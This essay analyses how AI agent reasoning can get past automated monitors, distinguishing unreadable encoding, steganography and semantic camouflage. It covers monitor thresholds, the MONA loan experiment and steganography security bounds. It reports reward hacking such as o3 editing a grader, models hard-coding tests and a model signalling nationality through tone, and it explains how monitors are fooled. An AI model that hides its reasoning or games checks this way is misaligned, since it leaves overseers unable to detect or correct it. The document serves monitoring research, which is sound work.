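# Semantic camouflage versus encoding: two ways AI text can escape automated monitors

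## What an automated monitor reads and how it decides

An automated monitor is a system, usually a language model, that reads what an AI agent writes and does and scores how suspicious it looks. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. It usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Text can get past a monitor by being unreadable (encoding) or by being readable and sounding ordinary (semantic camouflage). Anyone deciding how far to trust a monitor needs to know which of these it handles worse, and that depends on how the monitor decides.

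Developers use monitors because agents produce far more text than people can read. Current systems browse the internet, write and run code and collaborate with other agents, among other things, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). It used AI for much of the reading, and spent roughly $400,000 on it. AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers run inside their own companies, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*.

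### An agent that hard-codes the answers

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to write a function that calculates delivery charges. An automatic test runs the function on twenty sample orders and compares the results with the correct charges. The agent can open the test file, and it writes code that recognises those twenty orders and returns the expected answers, without working out the pricing rule. The function passes every test but is useless for any other order.

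Programmers call this hard-coding. It is a simple case of reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. Real agents do similar things. Hall and Thompson describe a METR test in which OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that solved a programming-contest problem. The model shared a software library with the grader, and it edited the scoring function so that every submission passed. It described this in plain English in its chain of thought. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites a benchmark by Rank and colleagues in which an AI judge raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents.

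### Actions, reasoning or both

The judge in that benchmark reviewed the agents' actions and their results, including code, script outputs and data pipelines. Other monitors read only the chain of thought, and others read everything. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor in any of these arrangements.

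In the delivery function, an action-only monitor would see a list of twenty orders with twenty stored results. The list looks odd, but legitimate programs also contain tables of stored values, so a monitor that had not compared the list with the test file might not flag it. A reasoning-only monitor would see what the agent wrote about its plan but would have no code to check it against. A monitor that read both the code and the reasoning could compare them.

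*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, should be informative. The first is that some tasks require it. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result computed in a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which works as a kind of scratch memory. The second reason is that models often write their reasoning down even when they could manage without it.

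Developers reward a reasoning model mainly for its final answer and usually do not score its chain of thought directly. Training therefore puts less pressure on the chain of thought than on the answer to look helpful and harmless. This probably helps explain why models have written things as blunt as "Let's hack" shortly before doing so.

Access to the reasoning does seem to help monitors. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors reading the chain of thought outperformed action-only monitors in practical settings, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. It also found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent improved when it had more computation for each case, and improved faster with added computation when it could read the agent's reasoning. A clean chain of thought still doesn't prove good conduct. Korbak and colleagues point out that some harmful actions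 need little reasoning, and that a model may do the incriminating part internally and write down only the rest. The advantage of reading the reasoning may also not last, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties behind it are weakening.

### From text to alarm

A single monitoring decision has four stages, and the delivery function can go through all of them.

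The system first assembles the text the monitor will read. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for these agents receives the whole conversation, including instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. Incomplete coverage is an obvious weakness at this stage, because a monitor cannot flag text it never receives. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running at the time.

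The monitor then reads the text alongside its instructions about what counts as misconduct and returns a suspicion score. Suppose the delivery run scores 72 on a scale from 0 to 100. To produce that score, the monitor had to identify what the agent was doing and judge that it was wrong, and it could have failed at either task.

The monitor then compares the score with a threshold that the operator chose in advance. A score of 72 raises an alarm if the threshold is 60, but not if it is 80. So "the monitor missed it" can mean that the monitor gave the run a low score, or that it gave a fairly high score that was still below the threshold.

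Finally, a program or a person responds. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking the flagged output, replacing it with a safer action, or reviewing it in more depth. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, can stop a conversation or send an alert. The guide says a flag means that the agent's actions need review, but does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent without pausing it, the action may already be complete when the alert arrives. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's internal monitor also worked after the event, reviewing each session within 30 minutes of its end and giving suspicious ones a category and a severity level.

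Large systems chain several such decisions together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal states. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human responders. One advantage is that later stages can discard false alarms before people spend time on them.

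### Why the threshold cannot simply go lower

Two numbers describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. The catch rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that human reviewers at METR had labelled. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless transcripts raised an alarm, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. These are good results for some purposes. Suppose, though, that a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and 100 of them are bad. The middle row below uses the sandbagging figures, and the other two rows use invented figures to show what happens on either side.

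| Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 2,075 | 5% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 575 | 14% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 50 | 99 | 149 | 34% |

If the company's staff can review 150 alarms a day, the company can use only the high threshold, which catches 50 of the bad runs. Lower thresholds would catch 80 or even 95, but there are 99 harmless runs for every bad one, so flagging even a small percentage of the harmless runs produces more alarms than the staff can review.

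The trade-off between catching sabotage and raising false alarms is much worse when detection is harder. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) asked auditors how likely it was that an agent had sabotaged a piece of research. After 90 minutes, counting every answer of 54% or more as an alarm caught 51% of the sabotage and flagged 31% of the harmless work. Lowering the cut-off to 30% caught 82% of the sabotage but flagged 73% of the harmless work, so the alarms barely distinguished between the two. If one transcript in a hundred contained sabotage and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of the flags at the higher cut-off would be real.

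Real deployments need even stricter thresholds. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and that about 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by its own staff. That is fewer than one run in ten thousand. A 5% false-positive rate over ten million harmless runs would have produced half a million false alarms. The comparison is rough because it omits any lower-severity alerts, but it suggests that a catch rate measured at a 5% false-positive rate may be a poor guide to what the same monitor would catch at a threshold a large company could tolerate.

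The catch rate on real traffic is also unknown. Calculating it requires a count of all bad runs, including those no one noticed, and that count exists only for test sets that someone has built or labelled. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how much its monitor misses in open-ended use, though it found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees presumably report the conduct that is easiest to notice.

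More false alarms are acceptable when responding to them takes little effort. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with a high false-positive rate can be useful if the response to an alarm is just to have the model try again. Hall and Thompson think AI auditors are already very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, which does not require catching every case, but they do not think the auditors they tested are good enough where nearly every case matters.

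### Legible, faithful and monitorable

How well a monitor performs also depends on the text it reads. Researchers use three easily confused terms for the quality of that text.

Legibility is how easily an outside reader can follow a chain of thought. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report it on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model calibrated against human ratings as the grader. By design, the grade does not measure whether the reasoning is correct or honest.

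Faithfulness is how far the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer or action. It is harder to measure because it requires evidence about the model's computation apart from what the model wrote. For instance, researchers might change something in the question that shifts the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can use what it sees to predict a stated property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent hard-coded the test answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) notes that monitors may use actions or a model's internal activations as well as its chain of thought. Monitorability therefore depends on the agent, the monitor and what the monitor can access, so the same agent can be easy to monitor in one setup and hard in another.

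The delivery function shows how legibility, faithfulness and monitorability can differ. The agent could settle on the stored answers immediately, then write several clear paragraphs deriving a pricing rule that its code never uses. Davies and Bearman call this kind of reasoning post-hoc rationalisation, because it justifies an answer that was already fixed. The text would score 4 for legibility and very poorly for faithfulness. A monitor that read only the reasoning would probably miss the mismatch, while one that could also read the code would have a fair chance of detecting that the rule is missing. Monitorability could therefore be low or reasonably high, depending on the monitor's access.

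### Three accounts of the same shortcut

Now keep the hard-coded function exactly as it is and vary only what the agent writes beforehand.

In the plain admission, the agent states that it will store the expected answers because that is quicker than solving the task. The text is legible and, as far as anyone can tell, faithful, so a competent monitor can detect the shortcut just by reading it.

In the unreadable text, the agent's reasoning is a string of symbols or fragments that an outsider cannot follow. It might contain the same admission or nothing of interest. A monitor can detect that the text makes no sense, and has to decide how suspicious to treat it as being.

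The ordinary-sounding account is readable throughout and contains no hidden code. The agent mentions the stored values but describes them as a programmer might describe normal engineering, as a sensible way to handle known cases. A monitor can read all of it without difficulty and still decide that nothing is wrong.

The code is identical in all three runs, so an action-only monitor has no basis for scoring them differently. If a monitor that also reads the reasoning flags one run and passes another, the difference is due to how the reasoning is worded.

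## Encoding, steganography and camouflage told apart

The three accounts of the delivery function differ only in their wording, and two questions separate them. The first is whether the text looks normal, meaning that an agent doing the job honestly might have written it. The second is whether a careful reader without a key can recover what matters, which in this example is that the agent hard-coded the answers. A key is anything the reader needs beyond ordinary competence in the language, such as a cipher setting, a list of code words or a private agreement about what a phrase stands for.

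| | A careful reader without a key can recover what matters | A careful reader without a key cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The text looks wrong** | Plain admission: the agent writes that it will store the expected answers because that is quicker | Unreadable encoding: the agent writes symbols or fragments that an outsider cannot follow |
| **The text looks normal** | Semantic camouflage: the agent describes the stored values as a sensible way to handle known cases | Steganography: the agent writes an unremarkable paragraph about pricing, and a hidden pattern in it carries the plan |

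In the steganographic version, which is new, the agent discusses weight bands and postcodes while using some seemingly arbitrary feature of the prose to pass the real plan to its later steps. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) gives the choice between synonyms as an example of such a feature. A reader would find the thoughts they expected and have no reason to look further.

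The answers to both questions depend on who is reading. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that a message in French can be full of information and still be useless to readers who understand only English. The answers also depend on what the reader wants to know. In one experiment, the researchers inserted remarks about being under evaluation into some of a model's written solutions to maths and multiple-choice questions. They then scrambled words in the solutions with a simple cipher that left the numbers unchanged. The scrambled solutions helped an outside model answer the questions about as much as clean copies helped the original model. But the more words the researchers scrambled, the worse the outside model became at detecting the inserted remarks.

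For monitoring, the relevant reader is a capable language model that has no inside knowledge and must judge whether the agent is misbehaving.

### Cases that test the definitions

A foreign language is the easiest of the awkward cases. A monitor that can read only English can't read a chain of thought in French, but the operator can solve this by switching to a monitor that can read both languages and judge the content. Reading French does require a key in a loose sense, but the key is public and most large language models already have it. Text can also be in French without anyone intending to evade the monitor.

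Schulz describes a related but harder case, which he calls alien reasoning. A model might develop concepts so far from human ones that reading its reasoning would be like a layperson reading a proof in very abstract mathematics. The words might be familiar, but the reader would lack the knowledge needed to connect them, and there would be no simple translation. This belongs with unreadable encoding, although the reader would need background knowledge more than a decoding key.

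A private shorthand needs a key, because outsiders don't know the convention, but it can arise without intent. Schulz reports that OpenAI's o3 model used unusual terms in non-standard ways in its reasoning, forming a dialect that can be hard to interpret. He suggests that such dialects could arise much as the languages of isolated human populations drift apart, or because developers reward models for keeping their reasoning short. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues reproduce a sample of o3's odd wording and say it is unclear whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoding. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of the ways models might reason out of sight, calls this "linguistic drift" and recommends that people stop calling it steganography. That seems right, since a reader can see that the wording is odd.

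Replacing one word with another can produce semantic camouflage, steganography or encoding. If the replacement still describes the thing, even if flatteringly, it is a euphemism. This is semantic camouflage, because a careful reader can work out what the word refers to. If the replacement is arbitrary but the sentence still reads normally, the text is steganographic and the reader needs a key. If the replacement looks out of place, it is a small piece of unreadable encoding.

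Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, use the word "steganographic" more broadly. They penalised a model for using certain words, and it learned to write stray letters in their place, which they called steganographic. Their definition requires only that a given monitor fails to detect the reasoning and that the model really uses the text to do the task. Their monitor just searched for forbidden strings, so even an obvious synonym could get past it.

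How much a careful reader can work out without the key varies widely. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips using code words for heads and tails. An outside model that knew none of one model's four code words missed 92% of the benefit that the writer got from the text, while one that knew two of the four missed only 29%. In another pairing, the outside model faced only two code words, knew neither, and missed 70%. The number of unknown words is therefore a poor guide to how well they conceal the meaning. When the researchers made the outside model reason about the text for longer, it worked out the code words more often and missed less, so a monitor might need the key only if its reasoning time is short.

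The table covers only text that carries the relevant information in some form, so simple omission falls outside all four cells. Suppose the agent writes only that it will now produce the function, and doesn't mention stored answers. The text looks normal and a careful reader can't recover what matters from it. Without this condition, it would therefore count as steganography, even though it contains no hidden message for a key to reveal.

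A model can omit reasoning from its chain of thought without intending to hide it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning more briefly and had another model rate how complete and understandable its chains of thought were, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The drop was modest, but it happened without any reward for concealment.

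The same researchers also describe a case close to the delivery example. They trained a coding model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model often described a general solution in its chain of thought and then wrote a program that hard-coded the tests, so the reasoning was readable but false. For a monitor without access to the code, this amounts to omission, because the shortcut appears nowhere in the reasoning.

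Finally, the agent might sincerely believe its rationalisation, perhaps having concluded that storing known values is good engineering here. No key is needed to read the text, and a deceptive agent could write the same words, so a monitor that accepted one explanation would accept the other. Semantic camouflage is therefore better defined by its effect than by the writer's purpose. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* has a similar category called "dazzling", in which the AI manipulates the monitor into believing that its behaviour is benign, including through after-the-fact justifications and excessive verbosity. But "manipulates" suggests a purpose, which a monitor can rarely establish from the text.

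Intent still matters once someone has caught the problem, because a mistaken agent may only need correcting, while one that was deceiving its overseers may look for another way to deceive them. The agent's conduct matters too. In the delivery example, a sentence about handling known cases efficiently is camouflage because the function is useless for other orders. The same sentence would be a fair description of a program that really does have a few special cases.

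### The loan applicants

Researchers have disagreed about one experiment that falls close to the line between steganography and camouflage. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a Gemini 1.5 Flash model invented loan applications. The model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant from its summary alone. A separate copy of Flash monitored the summaries. It scored each one for any discussion of nationality, including indirect allusions, and the model lost reward when the score was high.

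The researchers had deliberately biased the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. In 70% of cases, that decision also matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, so a model that ignored nationality could be right only about 70% of the time. To do better, it had to get information about nationality past the monitor and into the decision.

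A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, did this. It beat the 70% ceiling while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications and kept the original answers, the model's performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality.

The model conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, leaving her $355. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When it listed her as English, the model wrote that she had very little disposable income and that the narrow margin needed careful consideration. Both summaries included the same figures. In other cases, the model made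 an applicant look worse by emphasizing information missing from the application, such as a credit history.

Farquhar and colleagues call this steganographic encoding, and there is a reasonable case for the term. The summaries looked like ordinary financial assessments, and a monitor told to look for nationality found almost nothing. The summaries still carried the information from one step to the next, and the model used it.

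The researchers also found some evidence that the signal became more private during training. They gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Flash and asked it to make the decisions. Early in training, the model had only a small advantage over this copy, which suggests that the slanted wording worked on any reader. Its advantage later grew. The researchers concluded that the model had become better at decoding nationality from its own summaries, in a way that made the summaries less useful to the untrained copy. The summaries therefore begin to resemble text encoded with a key, because the model that wrote them understands them better than an equally capable outsider does.

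Artem Karpov, a researcher who studies hidden reasoning in language models, objected to calling the loan summaries steganography. He argued that nothing in them is illegible, because anyone can read a negative or questioning tone, even if readers interpret it differently. He reserves the term for text that looks innocuous and also needs a special method of interpretation. He compared the summaries to a dog whistle, a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but signals something to a particular audience. He also considers it debatable whether a single bit of information, conveyed by a contextual hint, counts as an encoded message. He considers hiding without a secret key less dangerous, because an overseer can run the same text through the same model and see the output.

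Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues later ran their own version of the experiment, and their results mostly support Karpov. They trained a small Qwen model to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones without naming a nationality. It then made the "correct" decision about 90% of the time. An untrained version of the same model got at least as much information from the summaries about both nationality and the decision as the trained one did. The researchers call this a public encoding, because any capable model can pick up the cues.

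The later experiment doesn't completely settle the original case, because the researchers trained the tone in on purpose and so could not test whether Farquhar and colleagues' model had also developed a more private signal. But the trained model's large advantage over the untrained copy is weaker evidence of such a signal than it first appears, because a similar advantage can arise without any code. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a second model with MONA, a method designed to prevent this kind of behaviour. That model wrote neutral summaries and made decisions that did not depend on nationality, yet it gained a similar advantage, apparently because it had learned how to make the decision. The drop in the untrained copy's performance is better evidence, though it could also mean that the trained model had learned to rely on subtler differences in tone.

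On the evidence so far, the tone counts as semantic camouflage, but whether the summaries contained anything more is still open. Either way, the monitor was poorly placed to detect the pattern, because it scored each summary separately. A reader can tell from one summary that its tone is gloomy, but has to compare applicants to see that the tone varies with nationality. Lacking that comparison is a different problem from lacking a key to decode the text.

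In one run of the same experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned. The result bears on intent because pressure from the monitor can't explain the tone, at least in that run.

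### When "encoded" and "steganographic" mean the same thing

The loan dispute is partly about vocabulary, which researchers use inconsistently. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) treats steganography, the hiding of information in seemingly benign text, as one type of encoded reasoning. Schulz does too, listing steganography beside linguistic drift and alien reasoning. Skaf and colleagues do not require the text to look ordinary.

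The broad usage in the first of these papers makes sense because its measure, the steganographic gap, does not depend on how a text looks. The gap is how much more useful the text is to a reader who can decode it than to an equally able reader who cannot. An obvious cipher and a perfectly disguised message can therefore have the same gap.

However, appearance matters a great deal to someone choosing a monitor. Suppose a vendor reports that its monitor catches 95% of steganographic reasoning, but tested it only on visibly scrambled text. A buyer who understood "steganographic" in its narrow sense would expect the monitor to find messages hidden in normal prose, which the test didn't include. The confusion can also make people complacent. If a study finds that models reason badly in cipher and reports this as a failure of steganography, readers may conclude that models can't get anything past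 a monitor in ordinary-looking text. The loan model did, and it needed to convey only whether an applicant was English or Welsh.

It is safer to reserve "encoding" for text that looks unreadable, unless a writer defines it differently, and to use "steganography" for encoding hidden in text that looks normal. Tone, euphemism and flattering description need a separate name because they contain nothing to decode.

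### Missing, illegible or misjudged

The table classifies texts, whereas Anwar, Bakker and colleagues classify monitoring failures into three levels, according to where the relevant information gets lost.

The chain of thought may lack the information needed to predict the model's behaviour. The researchers call this a lack of Shannon information, after Claude Shannon's mathematical measure of how much a message reduces uncertainty. The information may instead be present in a form that humans or other models can't easily understand, which is a lack of legibility. Or the chain of thought may state the information clearly and the monitor may still predict wrongly, which they call monitor failure.

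Omission leaves information missing from the text, and so does the coding model's description of a general solution it never wrote. Unreadable encoding and private dialects are legibility failures. Foreign languages are too, if the monitor wasn't trained to read them.

Steganography also belongs under legibility, because the relevant information is in the text but the monitor can't extract it. The fit is awkward, though, since the visible prose may be easy to read. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, for example, uses a judge model to rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The two scores are combined as a geometric mean, so a low score on either lowers the result. A steganographic text with a fluent cover story could score well on legibility, and also on coverage if the cover story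 seemed to lead to the right output.

Semantic camouflage is mainly a monitor failure. In the ordinary-sounding account of the delivery function, the agent mentions the stored values, but the monitor misjudges their significance. There is no sharp boundary between camouflage and missing information. If the agent writes that it will store results for the known orders, it has disclosed the fact. If it writes that it will treat known cases efficiently, a reader might or might not guess what that involves. If it mentions only an efficient design, it has omitted the fact. A monitor can also fail when the admission is plain, for example by overlooking one incriminating sentence in a transcript millions of tokens long.

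The researchers consider missing information the most acute of the three problems, because a chain of thought that adds nothing to the prompt can't help any monitor, however capable. Their training method addresses that problem, and they say that legibility and the reliability of monitors still need work. Their rating is similarly limited because it scores the text for coverage and legibility, while whether a monitor fails depends on which monitor reads it. The ordinary-sounding account of the delivery function could score close to 4 on both and still get past a monitor.

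Access to the agent's code can make up for information missing from its reasoning, but it helps less when the monitor has misjudged a clear statement. If the agent has mentioned the stored answers and called them good practice, the code mostly confirms what the monitor has already read. The monitor would need evidence that could change its judgement, such as a trial on a twenty-first order.

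## Hiding what a message says and hiding that there is a message

Cryptographers distinguished unreadable messages from innocent-looking ones long before there were AI agents to monitor. A cipher hides only a message's content, while steganography also hides the fact that there is a secret message. The difference matters most when whoever inspects the messages can block them, because they can block an encrypted message as soon as they notice it, without decoding it.

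### The warden's rule

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons presented the standard statement of the problem in 1983, as a story about a prison. Two accomplices sit in widely separated cells, and the warden's agents carry every message between them. The warden suspects they want to plan an escape, but he lets them write because he hopes to deceive one of them with a forged or altered message. He passes on only messages that he can read in full and considers harmless. The prisoners accept this because they have no other way to communicate. They expect forgeries, so they insist on being able to check that each message is genuine.

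Under this rule even the strongest cipher is useless, because the warden can refuse to deliver a letter he can't read. In the version in *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002), he also puts both prisoners in solitary confinement if he detects any code. The prisoners therefore need letters that the warden can read from beginning to end without becoming suspicious.

Simmons's own solution left the wording of the letter unchanged. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explained that the prisoners can hide a message in part of the data that proves a letter genuine. If each letter carries 20 bits of this data, for example, they could use 8 for the hidden message and keep 12 for detecting forgeries. An agent's chain of thought normally has no such data attached, so anything hidden in it has to be in the text itself.

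### Letters about dolls

Wartime postal censors, like the warden, checked letters for hidden messages. The FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman* describes a letter from Portland, Oregon, to Buenos Aires that censors intercepted because of its unusual contents and brought to the FBI in February 1942. The letter mentioned three "Old English dolls" left at a "wonderful doll hospital" for repairs, as well as fish nets and balloons. The FBI's cryptographers concluded that the dolls were probably warships, the hospital a shipyard and the fish nets the submarine nets protecting West Coast ports.

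Four more letters to the same address came back undeliverable. The four women named as senders had not written them, but recognised details of their own lives in them. All four had corresponded with Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll shop owner who had forged their signatures. One letter described a damaged Siamese temple dancer, "tore in the middle" but now repaired. Dickinson wrote it a few days after the aircraft carrier Saratoga left Puget Sound, and the cryptographers took the dancer to be a torpedoed carrier. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop* explains three dolls from another letter. An old fisherman with a net over his back stood for an aircraft carrier behind an anti-submarine net, an old woman carrying wood for a battleship with a wooden deck, and a little boy for a destroyer. Dickinson pleaded guilty in 1944 to breaking the censorship law and admitted that the dolls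 stood for ships damaged at Pearl Harbor.

In the four-cell table, the doll letters are steganography. Dickinson meant them to pass as a collector's correspondence, and the reader needed a key because "fisherman doll" doesn't mean "aircraft carrier" in ordinary English. A letter using semantic camouflage would have openly mentioned the ships and their repairs but made this sound like harmless local news.

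The letters were a clumsy example, though. They looked odd enough for a censor to stop one, which puts them close to the row of texts that look wrong. The key was also easy to guess in places, since a doll hospital is a fairly natural stand-in for a shipyard, and the FBI could check its guesses against the movements of real ships. A censor unaware of those movements would have had much less to check guesses against. Much of the evidence against Dickinson came from outside the letters, including typewriters at hotels where she had stayed and banknotes that the FBI traced to Japanese officials.

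### How ordinary a text has to look

The cryptographer Christian Cachin put a number on how closely a set of hidden messages resembles ordinary correspondence. Let P_C be the probability distribution of ordinary texts and P_S the distribution of texts with hidden messages. A scheme for hiding messages is ε-secure if

D(P_C || P_S) ≤ ε

where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, take a text that an ordinary writer might send and divide its probability under P_C by its probability under P_S. Take the logarithm of that ratio to base 2, then average the result over all ordinary texts, counting common ones more heavily. The answer is in bits. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case no test of the text can tell them apart and the scheme is perfectly secure.

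Suppose fourteen out of fifteen letters with hidden messages look exactly like ordinary letters, while the fifteenth contains something no ordinary prisoner ever writes. Every ordinary letter is then 15/14 times as probable under P_C as under P_S, so the relative entropy is log₂(15/14), or about 0.1 bit.

The size of ε limits what any warden can achieve, however clever he is. Consider a warden who never raises a false alarm. His decisions sort all letters into two groups, passed and flagged. Sorting texts into groups discards detail, so it can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart, and the relative entropy between the grouped versions is also at most ε. This warden passes every ordinary letter. If he also passes a share m of the letters with hidden messages, the relative entropy between the grouped versions is log₂(1/m). So

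log₂(1/m) ≤ ε, and therefore m ≥ 2^(−ε)

With ε = 0.1, he misses at least 93% of the hidden messages. In the example, he catches the one letter in fifteen that is detectable and misses the rest, which is the best anyone could do.

Tolerating false alarms doesn't help him much. If he flags 5% of ordinary letters and catches a share c of the hidden messages, the same grouping argument gives

0.05 × log₂(0.05/c) + 0.95 × log₂(0.95/(1 − c)) ≤ ε

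With ε = 0.1, his catch rate can be at most about 17%. The AI auditors that Hall and Thompson tested caught around 80% of sandbagging at the same false-positive rate. By this formula, they could do that only if the relative entropy between the honest and sandbagging transcripts was at least 1.9 bits, so the sandbagging models were far from matching honest ones.

Hidden messages are harder to conceal over a long correspondence. If the letters are independent, their relative entropies add, so ten letters at 0.1 bit each come to 1 bit. A warden who sees all ten and never raises a false alarm might then miss only half of the prisoners who are hiding messages. The same applies to an agent that completes thousands of runs, if someone examines the runs together.

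Unreadable text has no such protection. A prisoner who always writes in cipher never produces an ordinary letter, so every ordinary letter has zero probability under P_S. This makes the ratio in the calculation infinite, and the relative entropy with it. No finite ε applies, and the guaranteed share of missed messages falls to zero. If ordinary prisoners write only readable letters, the warden can catch every cipher with no false alarms by flagging everything he can't read. The strength of the cipher doesn't matter, because it affects only whether he can work out the contents.

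The bound on missed messages holds for any two sets of texts, so it applies to honest and camouflaged explanations even when nothing is encoded. If agents that hard-code answers use almost the same descriptions of their work, at almost the same rates, as agents with a good reason to store a few values, a monitor that reads only those descriptions can't reliably tell the two groups apart.

### Wardens with limited computing power

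Cachin's guarantee holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power, which no real warden has. Hopper and colleagues instead defined security against wardens who must finish their computations in a reasonable time.

Their definition is a game. The warden can draw as many samples of ordinary messages as he has time for. He also has access to a mystery source, which either hides messages he chooses in its output or ignores them and produces ordinary text. He knows everything about the hiding method except the key, and has to guess which kind of source it is.

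The warden's advantage is his catch rate (the probability that he answers "hidden" when the source is hiding messages) minus his false-positive rate (the probability that he gives that answer when it isn't). The scheme is secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible, meaning that as the key gets longer, the advantage eventually falls below one divided by any fixed power of the key's length.

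In the 2009 journal version, which has the same title, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that secure steganography in this sense is possible under two conditions, and impossible if either fails. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. The second is that the sender can draw samples of ordinary messages. Those messages also need some variety, because a prisoner can't hide anything in letters that are completely predictable.

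This result is discouraging for wardens, who lose even with nearly every advantage except the key. But the 2002 paper identifies a practical weakness in the supply of ordinary messages. The proofs assume a perfect source that can produce independent samples on request and even go back and try again. A person can't necessarily do this, and a real warden would exploit the difference.

A language model comes much closer to the perfect source, since it can generate as many plausible continuations of a text as needed. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues note that generative models are making statistically undetectable hiding increasingly practical. This concerns what someone could build around a model, however. They describe current models' own steganographic abilities as nascent, and had to simulate hidden reasoning to study it.

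### No trusted sample of innocent reasoning

Cachin's definition and the computational one both compare suspect text with ordinary text, so applying either to real messages requires some knowledge of ordinary text. A prison warden could get this by collecting letters from prisoners he has no reason to suspect, but nobody has an equivalent collection of chains of thought.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out that building a reference sample of innocent reasoning is circular, because researchers would first have to remove any reasoning that contained hidden messages, and detecting those messages is what they wanted the sample for. Borrowing a sample from another model doesn't solve the problem, because normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training procedures. The strange vocabulary in o3's reasoning, for example, would be an anomaly in another model but may be ordinary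 for o3. A difference from an earlier version of the same model would not show that the newer version was hiding anything either, because further training can change a model's style for innocent reasons.

Researchers often avoid defining normal text by asking another language model whether a chain of thought looks suspicious or illegible. The model's judgment still relies on an idea of normal text, but that idea is left unstated. This method can miss hidden messages that look normal and flag odd text that is a harmless by-product of training. Even a perfect sample of innocent reasoning would not help detect a perfectly secure scheme, because texts with hidden messages would have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones.

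### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues therefore measured what different readers could do with a text, rather than how it looks. If a text contains a hidden message worth hiding, a reader who can decode it should perform better on some task than an equally able reader who can't.

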